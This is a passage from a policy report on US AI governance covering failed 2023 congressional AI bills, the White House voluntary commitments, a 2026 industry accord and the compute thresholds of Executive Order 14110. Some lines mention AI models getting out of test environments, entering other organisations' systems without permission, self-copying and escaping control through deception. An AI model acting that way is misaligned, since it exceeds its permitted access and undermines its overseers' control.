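| Make agencies use the AI RMF | Federal AI Risk Management Act, S. 3205 | Moran (R), Warner (D) | 2 November | Federal agencies |
| Require reports and certification | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312 | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | 15 November | Mainly companies that use AI in listed ways |
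| Assign liability | No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, S. 1993 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 14 June | Companies that provide or use generative AI |
| Prevent one catastrophe | Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, H.R. 2894 and S. 1394 | Lieu (D), Markey (D) | 26 April (House) | The Defense Department |
| Prevent one catastrophe | AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, S. 2399 | Markey (D), Budd (R) | July | The health department |

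By 31 December 2023, only one of them had got past a committee.

| Stage | Bills that reached it, out of seven |
|---|---:|
| Referral to a committee | 7 |
| Committee approval | 1 |
| Floor vote | 0 |
| Enactment | 0 |

The exception was the AI Accountability Act, which would have required the Commerce Department to study ways to hold AI systems accountable. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that on 25 October it joined the list of bills awaiting action by the full House. It probably advanced furthest because it required only a study.

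The more ambitious *National AI Commission Act* (2023) would have created a commission of 20 members, ten chosen by each party, to recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework". The bill allowed 45 days for appointments, six months for an interim report and another six for a final one. Even if Congress had passed it on the day Representative Ted Lieu introduced it, the final recommendations might not have arrived until August 2024, and Congress would then have had to write a law. To keep this from becoming an excuse for delay, the sponsors stated that Congress could legislate in the meantime. Federal agencies, but not companies, would have had to give the commission information. If a company refused, the commission could only have notified the relevant congressional committees and investigative authorities.

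Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make the AI RMF compulsory for federal agencies. Under the bill, the Office of Management and Budget would have issued guidance requiring agencies to build the framework into their management of AI, according to the law firm Akin (2023). NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, so the bill would have made agencies document their decisions without limiting the risk they could accept. It could also have affected private suppliers through their government contracts. AIP's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

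Hawley and Blumenthal's much shorter liability bill would have removed Section 230's protection against civil claims and criminal charges that involve generative AI. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, presented it as a way to let injured people sue AI companies in state or federal court. Plaintiffs would still have had to prove their claims. For example, the law professor whom a chatbot falsely accused of harassment would have had to prove defamation.

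It was also unclear how much protection the bill would remove. Section 230 covers only what somebody else has written, and a chatbot composes its own text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, said in 2023 that it did not cover generative AI. The bill would have settled the question for chatbots, but it was broad enough that a website might also have lost its protection if a user retouched a photograph with an AI tool and posted it there with a defamatory caption.

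In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote if no senator objects. *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (Akin, 2023) reports that a technology trade group, a conservative advocacy group, the American Civil Liberties Union and others wrote jointly to the Senate's leaders to oppose the bill. They argued that it threatened free expression, content moderation and innovation. The Senate did not pass it.

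The two bills on catastrophic risks were narrow. The nuclear bill would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. The Defense Department had stated the same policy in 2022, but a statute would have stopped a later administration from dropping it on its own. Officials who deliberately violate a congressional spending ban can also face criminal charges. The biosecurity bill would have required the health department to assess whether AI, including open models, could help someone create a dangerous pathogen or chemical weapon. It placed no requirements on developers, although Amodei warned senators of much the same danger that month.

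### The Thune–Klobuchar bill and a frontier developer

Of the seven bills, only the one from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would have set up a system of reports, standards and fines for private companies. Under its text in the Congressional Record (2023), most of the duties fall on deployers, the companies that use or operate an AI system, and depend on what the AI system is for.

The lightest duty was to tell visitors that a website or app used generative AI. It would have covered chatbots from frontier developers such as OpenAI, and the travel company in the earlier example unless that company was small. The Commerce Department could have ordered an operator to comply within 15 days.

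A "high-impact" system was one developed specifically to make important decisions about someone's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. A bank that adapted a frontier model to decide on loans would have had to send the Commerce Department a report on the system's purpose, data, testing and safeguards before using it and every year afterwards. The bank would also have had to consider the practices in the AI RMF. The rule would probably not have covered a loan officer who consulted an ordinary chatbot about a loan, because the chatbot had not been developed specifically for lending.

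Stricter duties would have applied to "critical-impact" systems, which identify people from biometric data without their consent, directly run critical infrastructure or make important decisions in criminal justice. If an electricity company used the same frontier model to run part of the grid, it would have had to assess the risks at least 30 days before making the system publicly available, and again every two years. The assessment would have covered much of the AI RMF, including the seven trustworthy characteristics and the company's own risk tolerance. The company would then have had to certify for itself that the system met testing standards issued by the Commerce Department.

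The department could not have used its review of an assessment to stop a release. It might not have seen the assessment before the release, because the company had 90 days after finishing it to send a report. A company that finished its assessment 30 days before a release could have sent the report 60 days after the release.

The frontier developer's main duty to the bank and the electricity company was to give them the information they needed to comply. This included an overview of the training data, the model's size and design, its known capabilities and risks, and the uses that the developer permitted or prohibited. This information would have been valuable to a customer renting a model, but the developer could have withheld trade secrets and confidential business information, which might have included much of what the customer most wanted to know.

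| Duty | Bank's lending system | Grid system | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the Commerce Department | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certify compliance with testing standards | No | Yes | No |
| Give business customers information about the model | No | No | Yes |
| Tell website users about generative AI | Only if it generates content on a public site | Only if it generates content on a public site | Yes, for its own chatbot |

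Deployers also faced penalties. A company that used a high-impact or critical-impact system could have been fined up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the department could have banned a critical-impact system after an intentional violation. The section on penalties did not mention other developers or website operators. A developer that kept necessary information from the bank would have broken the law, but the bill does not appear to set a fine for doing so.

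The bill had no threshold for training compute and no test for dangerous capabilities. A developer could therefore have released a model that helped people make a biological weapon without assessing that danger for the government. It would have been difficult to apply the bill to such dangers, because it defined a "significant risk" as one that was severe, long-lasting and highly probable. A one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people would not have met that definition, because it is not highly probable.

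For hiring, credit and policing, these rules would still have been a real advance on voluntary guidance, since the public usually can't examine the decisions it depends on. They also suited Thune, who wanted basic rules to protect consumers while limiting government intervention, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill from Thune, Capito, Wicker ramps up AI innovation, accountability*. The bill's weakness was that it treated a frontier model as a component whose dangers came from how the customer used it.

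The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 31 July 2024, as LegiScan records, but did not formally report it to the full Senate until 18 December. The Congress ended 16 days later, and the bill died without a floor vote.

### Why no general law passed

Most bills fail, so it is not surprising that none had become law by December 2023. In the previous Congress, about 8% of the AI bills that Harris counted became law. The 2023–24 Congress had a year left, ChatGPT was 13 months old, and any bill needed support from both parties. It is harder to explain why Congress passed no general AI law afterward.

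Disagreement about the problem partly explains why Congress did not pass the seven bills. They addressed different harms, from unfair lending to nuclear war, and the guests at the eighth forum could not agree on whether catastrophe was a serious possibility. But Young said in November that he had found less disagreement than he expected about the role of government, which is consistent with the show of hands in September. Congress also often passes narrow laws while its members disagree about larger ones. Disputes over catastrophic risk can't explain why it didn't write into law the existing policy of human control over nuclear launches, which few openly opposed.

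The committee system made a comprehensive AI law harder to pass. The seven bills went to committees on science, commerce, homeland security, armed services and health. Hawley and Blumenthal held their hearings in a Judiciary subcommittee, but their liability bill went to the Commerce Committee. A comprehensive law would have needed the support of several chairs, and any of them could have delayed it. Schumer designed his forums to work around this problem, then returned the subject to the committees. But the Thune–Klobuchar bill needed approval from only one Senate committee, got it, and still didn't become law, so divided jurisdiction can't be the whole explanation.

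Fear of slowing innovation had a wider influence. Schumer made innovation his first principle, and his three co-hosts joined him in October on a bill that mainly required government reports and a programme to pay people who find flaws in AI systems. Opponents of the liability bill made the argument more forcefully. R Street Institute, in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, warned that the bill could stop the next digital revolution before it started. The Congressional Research Service sets out the opposing case that clear rules could help innovation by reducing legal uncertainty and increasing public trust. Which effect is larger depends on the rule. A notice on a chatbot costs very little, while a licence could delay a product for months. Concern about innovation is therefore a good argument against some of the proposals, but not against all regulation.

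Lobbying is the hardest explanation to test. The research group OpenSecrets counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, about three times as many as the year before. The count does not show what they asked for. OpenAI and Microsoft publicly supported licences that year, but a company can support regulation in principle and still oppose the details of every bill. The campaign against the liability bill is a clearer case of organised pressure, although civil-liberties groups joined it for their own reasons. Lobbying probably worked best on legislators who already feared slowing innovation and losing to China.

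The most convincing explanation combines these pressures with the Senate's rules. A cautious minority could block a general bill, and no version of the problem was urgent enough to unite 60 senators behind one solution.

### Congress since 2023

The four forum hosts published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. It followed the subjects of the forums and recommended that the government increase spending on AI research and development outside defence to at least $32 billion a year. On most questions of regulation, it encouraged committees to consider legislation and left the terms to them. The roadmap was not binding, and critics who had worried about industry's place at the forums could point out that it gave a definite spending figure but left open much of what companies would have to do.

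House leaders took a similar approach, setting up a task force of 24 members in February 2024. It published 66 findings and 89 recommendations that December. According to the Congressional Research Service, the task force favoured continuing to regulate AI sector by sector. Sector-by-sector regulation suits the bank's lending system better than the frontier model it is built on, because the model isn't specific to any sector.

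Congress has since acted on at least one specific harm. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires websites to remove them. Members of both parties could recognise and define this problem. A few weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposal to restrict state AI laws. By then Congress still had no general AI law of its own, and much of its debate was about whether to stop the states from regulating AI.

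A later bill from Representative Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte also concentrates on specific problems. According to Lieu's office, it would increase penalties for AI-enabled fraud, improve legal remedies for victims of deepfakes and protect whistleblowers who expose AI risks. The whistleblower provision could help the public learn about a dangerous frontier model, but only if an employee already knows of the danger and is willing to report it.

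Congress appears to have passed no general AI safety law by December 2026, so the Congressional Research Service's finding of June 2025 still holds.

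## The voluntary commitments made to the White House

While senators were still holding hearings, the White House sought commitments directly from AI companies. On 21 July 2023, President Biden hosted the seven firms listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each made the same eight promises about safety, security and public trust. On 12 September, eight more companies accepted a slightly revised list: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

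The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the July text, called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that reducing the risks of AI would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the second round as a bridge to government action. In the meantime, no official had the job of checking the promises, and their text set no penalty for breaking one.

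### The eight promises

| Commitment | Limited to new, more powerful models? | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with help from independent experts | Yes | Whether the company published its procedures |
| 2. Work towards sharing information about risks with companies and governments | No | Whether the company joined a forum |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Yes | Very little |
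| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes | Whether a reward programme exists |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Yes | Whether the company offers marking and detection tools |
| 6. Publish reports on capabilities, limits and risks | Yes | Whether the reports appeared and what they covered |
| 7. Give priority to research on risks to society | No | No defined result |
| 8. Use frontier AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | No | No defined result |

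The last two commitments had no measure of success. Under the seventh, companies promised "generally" to advance safety research and privacy and to protect children, and almost any large technology firm could point to something it had done. The fifth did not cover text. It applied only to systems introduced after a company had developed its watermarking method, and it set no date for developing one.

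The commitment on red-teaming was the most detailed. Companies promised to test major public releases for five kinds of risk: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; help with cyberattacks; the effects of giving a model tools, including control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and harms to society such as discrimination. Altman had proposed a test for self-copying in May, but as a condition of a licence. The July text did not specify how long testing should last or who counted as an expert. It also did not specify which result should stop a release, so a company could keep this promise even if it released a model that it had found gave real help with a weapon.

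The numbered commitment on testing tied it to public releases without specifying which came first, although officials wrote in the September fact sheet that companies would test their systems before release. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that the companies would have red-teamed their models before release anyway.

The second commitment was weaker than its heading suggests. The companies promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new dangers, but no company promised to supply any. A developer that found a way around its own chatbot's safeguards, and suspected that the same method worked on competitors' chatbots, could remain a member in good standing without telling them.

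The companies made more concrete promises about model weights. They would limit access to employees whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats and keep the weights in a secure environment. These promises mattered for public safety as well as for business, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. But the insider programme only had to be consistent with the protection a company gave its other valuable secrets, so a firm with poor security everywhere had a low standard to meet. The commitment also covered only unreleased weights, so Meta, which had published the weights of Llama 2 three days before the announcement, remained free to publish those of its next model.

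### Which models, and for how long

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so the promises to test, secure and report on models did not cover them.

For the companies that joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compared new models with the company's own most advanced model instead of the industry's. Suppose overall power could be scored, and the best model in the industry scores 100 while a company's own best scores 80. If the company then releases a model that scores 95, the September wording covers it but the July wording does not. The change was sensible because most of the September companies were not at the frontier and might otherwise have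 promised almost nothing about their models.

The September wording has its own gap, because it refers to models a company has "produced", whether or not it has released them. If a company keeps a model scoring 120 for internal use, the commitments would not cover a model scoring 110 that it then releases. Neither version covers a small model trained for one dangerous task, and a compute threshold would not cover it either. No score for overall power exists, and the White House did not explain how to tell whether one model was more powerful overall than another. In Executive Order 14110, it used training compute instead.

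The September text also had more qualifications. Companies would red-team and share information in ways consistent with privacy laws and contracts, and would concentrate on the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The second qualification is reasonable for a firm like Adobe, whose image tools are unlikely to help anyone make chemical weapons, but it was up to each company to decide which risks were relevant.

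Both groups of companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The companies did not specify whose regulations would count. If only federal ones do, the commitments should still be in effect in December 2026. California's 2025 act on frontier models covers only some of the commitments, but a company could argue that it has replaced those. President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not end the commitments, because the companies had made them separately from the order.

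### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce them?

The commitments would be hard to enforce as a contract, since the government promised the companies nothing in return and the July text does not name them. That leaves consumer-protection law. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the FTC could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice.

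Senior people from each company publicly affirmed the principles at the White House, and some companies repeated them on their own websites, as OpenAI did in *Moving AI governance forward*. According to Kelley Drye, the FTC can act on a promise to consumers wherever a company makes it, including a promise to follow voluntary principles. The agency has repeatedly pursued companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It also considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful drafting might not protect a company that had broken the spirit of its pledge. State authorities have nearly identical powers.

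The FTC has taken a similar position. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency warned firms selling access to AI models that they must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". That warning was about customers' data, however, and the law is harder to apply to a safety pledge.

The wording would immediately complicate enforcement. A company that promised red-teaming and did none would have made a false statement, but one that gave two testers a week with the model would arguably have kept its word, even if a weapons expert thought the exercise worthless. Kelley Drye concedes that the language leaves "wiggle room" and identifies testing and public reporting as commitments the FTC could act on immediately. Proving that a company had failed to "prioritize" research would be much harder.

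The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Under the test described in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a deceptive claim is one that is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The agency doesn't need to find a customer who was fooled, but the claim has to concern something that matters to customers' choices. Privacy promises meet that test easily because they are about the customer's own data. Promises about securing model weights are less likely to meet it, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis. A promise of outside testing is a better case, since the travel company in the earlier example might well rent one model over another because of it. But deception law protects buyers, and the frontier safety commitments were mostly for the benefit of other people, since those most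 at risk from a stolen model or an AI-assisted weapon may never have bought anything from the developer.

Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, so even a strong case depends on the agency's willingness to bring it. Kelley Drye predicted in 2023 that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the commitments, but the agency appears not to have brought any case over them by December 2026. Two AI cases from 2025, described in Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*, were about ordinary product claims. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it much less accurate. Cleo AI agreed to pay $17 million over allegedly misleading promises of quick cash advances.

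The agency has since shown more interest in the models themselves. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on companies that may be manipulating their AI systems' behaviour against consumers' reasonable expectations. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) calls the legal theory fairly aggressive. The FTC is evidently willing to stretch its power to police deception, but neither the proposal nor the 2025 cases concern a promise to red-team a model or secure its weights.

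The theory is therefore sound when a company plainly lies about a specific promise, but doubtful in most other cases. Its reach is also uncertain because, as Kelley Drye admits, most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have few chances to rule on the agency's reading of the law. A company could protect itself further by publicly withdrawing its commitment, since customers could hardly claim to rely on it after that.

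### What the companies did

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from their text and scores all 16 signatories, including Apple. A company received one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. The researchers used evidence up to 31 December 2024 and ignored press reports and leaks. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest and blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

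OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple had the lowest, 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The overall average was 53.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies that scored zero, out of 16 |
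|---|---:|---:|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 10 |

Protecting model weights is the weakest area in the study, whichever of its two averages is used. The abstract gives 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the results table gives 23%, with ten at zero. The difference is due to Palantir, which scores zero in one place and 100% in the other. The higher average fits the study's overall averages, so it is probably the final one.

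Some of the better scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the 16 companies did not make audio or image models, so many of them got a full score for marking content without having any to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result on any commitment. All 16 met the commitment to join a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by NIST's AI centre. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through their agreements to let the centre test their models. They were also the only two whose published red-teaming covered every kind of risk on the list.

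The low scores need equally careful reading, because a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it disclosed nothing. Except on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Wang and colleagues also scored each company on its main model without first checking whether that model was powerful enough for the commitments to apply, and they note that promises about model weights made little sense for firms that mostly do not develop models. The scores measure what the public could verify, which is fair for promises meant to earn public trust. On the frontier commitments, the public could often verify very little.

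The scores also do not show that the commitments changed any company's behaviour. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. These companies have the largest models and the most safety staff, and they might have done much the same without the commitments. To find out whether the commitments made a difference, someone would have had to record each company's practices before July 2023 and compare them with those of similar firms that made no pledge.

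The commitments are easier to defend as an experiment. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people called them a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in use. The red-teaming promise was followed by such a rule when Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results. But an experiment is useful only if someone records the results, and the White House set up no way to do that. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could have published a report on each commitment six months after making it, which would have taken little effort.

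### The accord of September 2026

AI companies made further promises to the White House in 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. All of these companies except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir and the founder of Amazon, whose companies had also made the 2023 commitments, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

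The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls on models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
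- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 by the end of 2023 | 6 |
| Stage covered | Mainly the public release of new models | Training and deployment |
| Who checks | Nobody named | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
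| Penalty for a breach | None | None |
| Relation to future law | Lasts until regulations cover the same issues | Applies whether or not the law requires it |

Including training is an improvement, because the 2023 promise to red-team public releases did little about a model that caused damage while its developer was still testing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the language on hacking to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models got out of test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of models entering other organisations' systems without permission.

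The other main advance is the outside auditor, but the accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditor or what standards apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. A company could hire a demanding evaluator with full access to its models, or a friendly one that reads its policies and interviews its managers. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will be audited against standards they wrote themselves. None of the accord's four layers mentions protecting model weights, marking AI-generated content or reporting to the public, all of which were on the 2023 list.

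Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation made official and reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told journalists it was only a start. In 2023 the White House wrote that managing AI would require new laws. The new text suggests only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops.

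The 2023 commitments had no deadlines, but the companies have since accepted some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

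These promises would be easier for the FTC to enforce than those of 2023, because whether a company has hired an independent auditor is a yes-or-no fact. The agency would still have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, and it would have to be willing to pursue companies that the president had just praised for policing themselves. From January, customers and journalists can at least ask each company who its auditor is. The auditor's findings go to the board, but none of the four layers requires the company to publish them.

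## Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty for large models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first seven companies made their promises at the White House. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 tasks in it for over 50 federal bodies. The tasks covered safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and relations with other countries. For example, the order required the State Department to make it easier for AI specialists to get visas, and the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear or biological threats. NIST had to write the guidance described earlier, and the Office of Management and Budget had to issue rules for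 agencies' own use of AI.

Most of Executive Order 14110 consisted of President Biden's instructions to his own administration, which did not bind anyone outside the government. In a few places, though, he told an agency to impose a duty on outside parties.

| Duty | Who would owe it | Source of the power | Agency's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on large models | Their developers | Defense Production Act | 28 January 2024 |
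| Report on large computing clusters | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses one | Defense Production Act | 28 January 2024 |
| Report foreign customers' large training runs | US cloud companies | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | 28 January 2024, for a proposal only |
| Make foreign resellers check their customers' identity | US cloud companies | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | 27 April 2024, for a proposal only |
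| Buy made-to-order DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework | Researchers with federal life-science funding | Terms of the funding | 24 October 2024 |

The DNA requirement bound only laboratories with federal funding, which could lose their grants if they ignored it. The other four duties come from section 4.2, the part of the order that mattered most to frontier developers. But that section directed the Secretary of Commerce to "require" the reports, so companies did not have to report anything under it until the department acted.

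### Which models counted

The duty to report on models concerned what the order calls dual-use foundation models. Under the definition in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), such a model meets five conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- The training generally used self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data, such as the next word, without labels written by people.
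- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, another word for weights.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, well enough to support powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target. The third is escaping human control through deception or concealment, which was Bengio's and Russell's main worry. Five weeks after the order put that worry into a federal definition, the guests at Schumer's eighth forum disagreed about whether to take it seriously.

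Under the order, a model could meet the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. This is sensible because such safeguards offer little protection once someone steals the weights.

The definition is hard to apply, though. It does not quantify words like "substantially" and "easily", and only testing can show whether a model meets the last condition, as with Altman's list of dangerous capabilities. Size is the only condition that anyone can check at a glance, and it excludes the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion weights, regardless of what someone has since trained that model to do.

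### What developers had to report

Developers had to report on any training they were doing or planned to do, and on how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report on their red-teaming, on who owned and held the model weights, and on how they secured those weights.

The duty also covered companies that showed an intent to develop such a model, so the government could learn of a large training run before it started. The voluntary commitments of July had no similar provision.

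For red-teaming, the order called for results from tests based on guidance that NIST still had to write. Until that guidance existed, a developer had to hand over the results of any tests it had conducted on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop or acquire biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
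- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could copy or spread itself.

The developer also had to describe what it had done to reduce the dangers. NIST's guidance on managing misuse was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order, so the interim list probably still applied.

Under the interim rule, a company had to share the results of any tests it had done, but section 4.2 did not require it to do any. A developer that never asked a biosecurity expert to examine its model, for example, had no biological results to report. The duty was therefore heaviest for the companies that tested most, and it gave less careful companies a small incentive not to test.

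Reporting under section 4.2 also gave the government no power over the model. A developer could report that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, release it the next day, and still have complied. The licensing proposals of that summer would have let a regulator refuse permission.

Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024) quotes Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public". The reports could serve that purpose only if companies ran good tests and sent the results in time. The order did not specify how much testing was enough or require a report before release.

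### The thresholds in numbers

The order told Commerce to replace the vague definition with technical conditions that a company could check for itself. Until Commerce did so, the reporting duty was to apply to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre, with its machines networked at over 100 gigabits a second, that had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

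OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-4, but a common outside estimate is about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers who placed GPT-4 "just under" the threshold, which is true only if one thinks in powers of ten.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly used for training. A cluster at the limit would therefore have needed about 100,000 H100s. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $3 billion.

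| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---:|
| How many H100 chips make a cluster at the limit? | 10^20 ÷ 10^15 | 100,000 |
| How long would it take to reach 10^26 operations at full speed? | 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds | 11.6 days |
| How long at 40% of full speed, a more realistic rate? | 10^6 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds | 29 days |
| How long would it take to match GPT-4's estimated total at full speed? | 2 × 10^25 ÷ 10^20 = 2 × 10^5 seconds | 2.3 days |
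| How long would it take to reach the biological threshold at full speed? | 10^23 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000 seconds | 17 minutes |

These figures depend on how one counts operations. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 chips would reach the limit if those operations counted. Nvidia also advertises a rate that assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros. Using that rate would double the speed again and reduce the number of chips needed to 25,000.

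The order did not specify which numerical precision to use when measuring a cluster against the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second. In September 2024 xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At the chip's listed 16-bit rate of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the cluster had a capacity of 9.89 × 10^19, about 1% below the threshold. At the 8-bit rate, its capacity was almost twice the threshold.

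The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one because models of DNA and proteins are usually much smaller than language models. A laboratory with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could cross it in about three days. But the threshold fits awkwardly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model, since a protein model with 3 billion weights is too small to qualify and its training data are arguably not broad. Yet the interim rule applied to "any model" above 10^23 operations. The more natural reading is that such a model counted, since the lower threshold would otherwise have had very little effect.

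### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose an American company trains a language model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. Outside experts then find that, with its safeguards removed, the model gives a biology student substantial help making a dangerous pathogen.

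The model meets all five conditions of the definition, but its developer would not have had to report it under the interim thresholds. To cross the threshold for models, the company would have had to train it on nearly 240 trillion tokens. The cluster would also have fallen below its threshold, because 16,000 H100s have only about a sixth of the reportable capacity. At 40% of full speed, they could finish the training in less than 12 days.

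A compute threshold is still a reasonable first filter, because in 2023 the models with the broadest abilities were generally those trained with the most computation. Biden's officials set the limit just above existing models to cover the next generation and leave small developers alone. The threshold's weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation.

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and programming. By the usual rule of thumb, training its base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the order's reporting threshold. The US reporting duty did not apply to DeepSeek, and an American company that used the same methods would not have had to report either.

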